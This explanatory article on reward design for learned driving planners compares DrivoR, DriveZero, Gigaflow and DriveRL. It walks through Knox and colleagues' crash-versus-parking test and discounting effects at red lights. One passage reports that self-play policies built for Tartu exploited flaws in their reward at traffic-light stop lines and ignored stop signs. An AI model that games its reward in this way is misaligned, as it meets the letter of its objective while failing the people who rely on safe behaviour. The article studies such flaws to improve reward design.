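*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a planner that combines human trajectories with written measures of good driving. One part of the network proposes trajectories from four camera images. For each training scene, the researchers adjust only the proposal closest to the human's trajectory, so the other proposals can remain different.

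A second part of DrivoR scores the proposals. During training, a program with exact information about the scene rates each one for collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel, time to collision, comfort and progress. The scorer learns to predict those six ratings from the images, whereas TreeIRL's scorer learns which candidate most resembles the human's choice. DrivoR's scorer gets ratings for every proposal, including dangerous ones that no human would demonstrate, but it can't learn a preference that those ratings don't cover.

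Users can change the weights on the six ratings without retraining. Suppose a gentle proposal scores 1 for comfort and 0.6 for progress, and a brisk one scores 0.5 and 0.9. In a simple weighted sum with equal weights, the gentle proposal wins by 1.6 to 1.4. Doubling the weight on progress makes the brisk one win by 2.3 to 2.2.

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains on real images with rule-based rewards and no human trajectories. DrivoR and DriveZero, which were both trained on extra simulated scenes, score higher. The next table compares their scores with the human driver's on NAVSIM.

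| | No collision | Stays on road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| DriveZero | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

DriveZero scored higher overall than the human only because it made more progress. The human did better on all three safety measures. Xiaomi's team shows scenes in which the human hesitated or stayed still although the road ahead was clear. The human may have been wasting time or responding to something missing from the recording, but the written score counts both as lost progress.

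### Crashing or staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They looked for terms that prescribe how to drive instead of measuring the outcome, rankings that people would reject, excessive tolerance of risk, and loopholes. They also treated missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete problem descriptions as warning signs.

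Thirteen of the 19 rewards prescribed how to drive, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre. Staying near the centre usually goes with good driving, but a car should move over to pass a cyclist. Penalising every moment off centre can also change which policy is best, because the penalty isn't potential-based shaping. The same objection applies to a learned reward that includes the car's offset from the centre, although the drivers' own departures from the centre help to set the weight on that feature.

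Knox and colleagues then compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. They could calculate both totals for nine rewards, and in seven the crash scored higher. A further test finds the crash risk at which driving and parking are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for each kilometre of a 10 km trip, 0 for parking and −C for crashing. Crashing halfway then gives a total reward of 5 − C. If C is 4, the total is 1, which is higher than the reward for parking.

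If C is 100, a trip that ends in a crash scores −95. Driving and parking have the same average score when 10p = 95(1 − p), which gives 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the failed one adds 5 km, so driving scores higher than parking on average as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km. With this reward, the break-even distance in kilometres always equals C. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so C would have to be about 829,000 for the break-even point to match their crash rate.

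Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

Gigaflow's reward does badly on this test too. A trip with one goal earns about 1 and a crash at 10 m/s loses 4, so driving would score higher than staying parked unless more than one trip in five ended in a crash. The trained policy crashes far less often than that, presumably because the simulator nearly always offers a safe way to the goal. Learning the reward from careful drivers wouldn't correct a crash penalty that is too low, because their recordings contain almost no evidence of how bad a crash is.

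### Red lights and other omissions

DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's team found that a policy trained without a red-light term ran red lights in 3.9% of scenes where the human driver had obeyed them. Adding the term reduced this to 2.0%, but the policy's nuPlan scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations. An engineer who tuned the reward to raise the benchmark score would therefore remove the term.

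Even with a penalty for running red lights, discounting can make running one more rewarding than waiting. Gigaflow discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 every 0.3 seconds. If the rewards ahead are worth 4, waiting 10 seconds lowers their present value by 0.13, but waiting 90 seconds lowers it by 1.04, which is more than the penalty of 1 for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. They report that the policy still waited at the longer lights that sometimes appeared in benchmarks.

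*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. The policies exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. However, they drove through intersections without collisions in scenarios the researchers constructed, and they almost always turned from the correct lane.

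### What human driving adds

A policy that practises among copies of itself naturally learns to rely on their cooperation. When two cars meet at a narrow gap, any consistent rule about who goes first avoids a crash, so a written reward may not favour the local rule that people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and adds a reward signal from a large model of human driving to address this. Xiaomi's team reports in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that a small amount of human driving data can steer self-play towards conventions compatible with people.

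Gigaflow's written reward led to safe driving, but at speeds and distances from nearby objects less typical of people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared it with other models on a Waymo challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62 overall, and the best model trained on recordings scored 0.66. Their collision scores were almost equal, but Gigaflow scored lower on speed (0.26 compared with 0.43) and on distance to nearby objects (0.32 compared with 0.38).

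For comfort, the best evidence comes from Motional's road tests, where adding the learned scorer to tree search made uncomfortable events rarer.

These results are better evidence for using human driving data than for inferring a reward from it. Lu and colleagues used the data for behavior cloning, and *SPACeR* uses it to measure how humanlike a movement is, without inferring what the driver wanted. TreeIRL comes closest to testing an inferred reward, but its scorer can also be seen as a behavior-cloning model that selects among trajectories.

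### Data, simulators and human effort

A written reward reduces the need for recordings but makes the simulator more important. Gigaflow used eight maps and no recorded driving, while DriveRL started its simulations from about 920,000 recorded scenes. By contrast, TreeIRL's scorer learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving. Methods that rank a fixed set of candidate trajectories need only a simple simulation of each one, but adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also needs a full simulator.

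Simulator errors can cause errors in the policy. Gigaflow's developers found that once crashes were rare, software bugs caused many of the remaining ones. They watched videos of the incidents, fixed the causes and retrained the policy many times. One problem was gaps in the maps, some less than a millimetre wide, which made a car between two lanes count as off the road.

Writing a reward by hand also takes repeated work. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. *SHRED* (2026), a self-play system from October, has separate rewards for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so its designers had more than one to get right. Learning a reward replaces some of this tuning with other work, such as choosing features, selecting candidate trajectories and removing unsuitable recordings.

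A written reward is easier to inspect. Anyone who reads DriveRL's list of terms can see that red lights are missing. A learned reward with two weights is just as readable if the scale of each feature is known, but DriveIRL's scorer has about 88,700 parameters. Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing with parking needs only the total reward of each drive, so engineers can also apply it to a neural network. Inspecting either kind of reward is not enough to tell how a policy trained on it will drive. The Tartu developers found the stop-line problem by analysing what their policies did.
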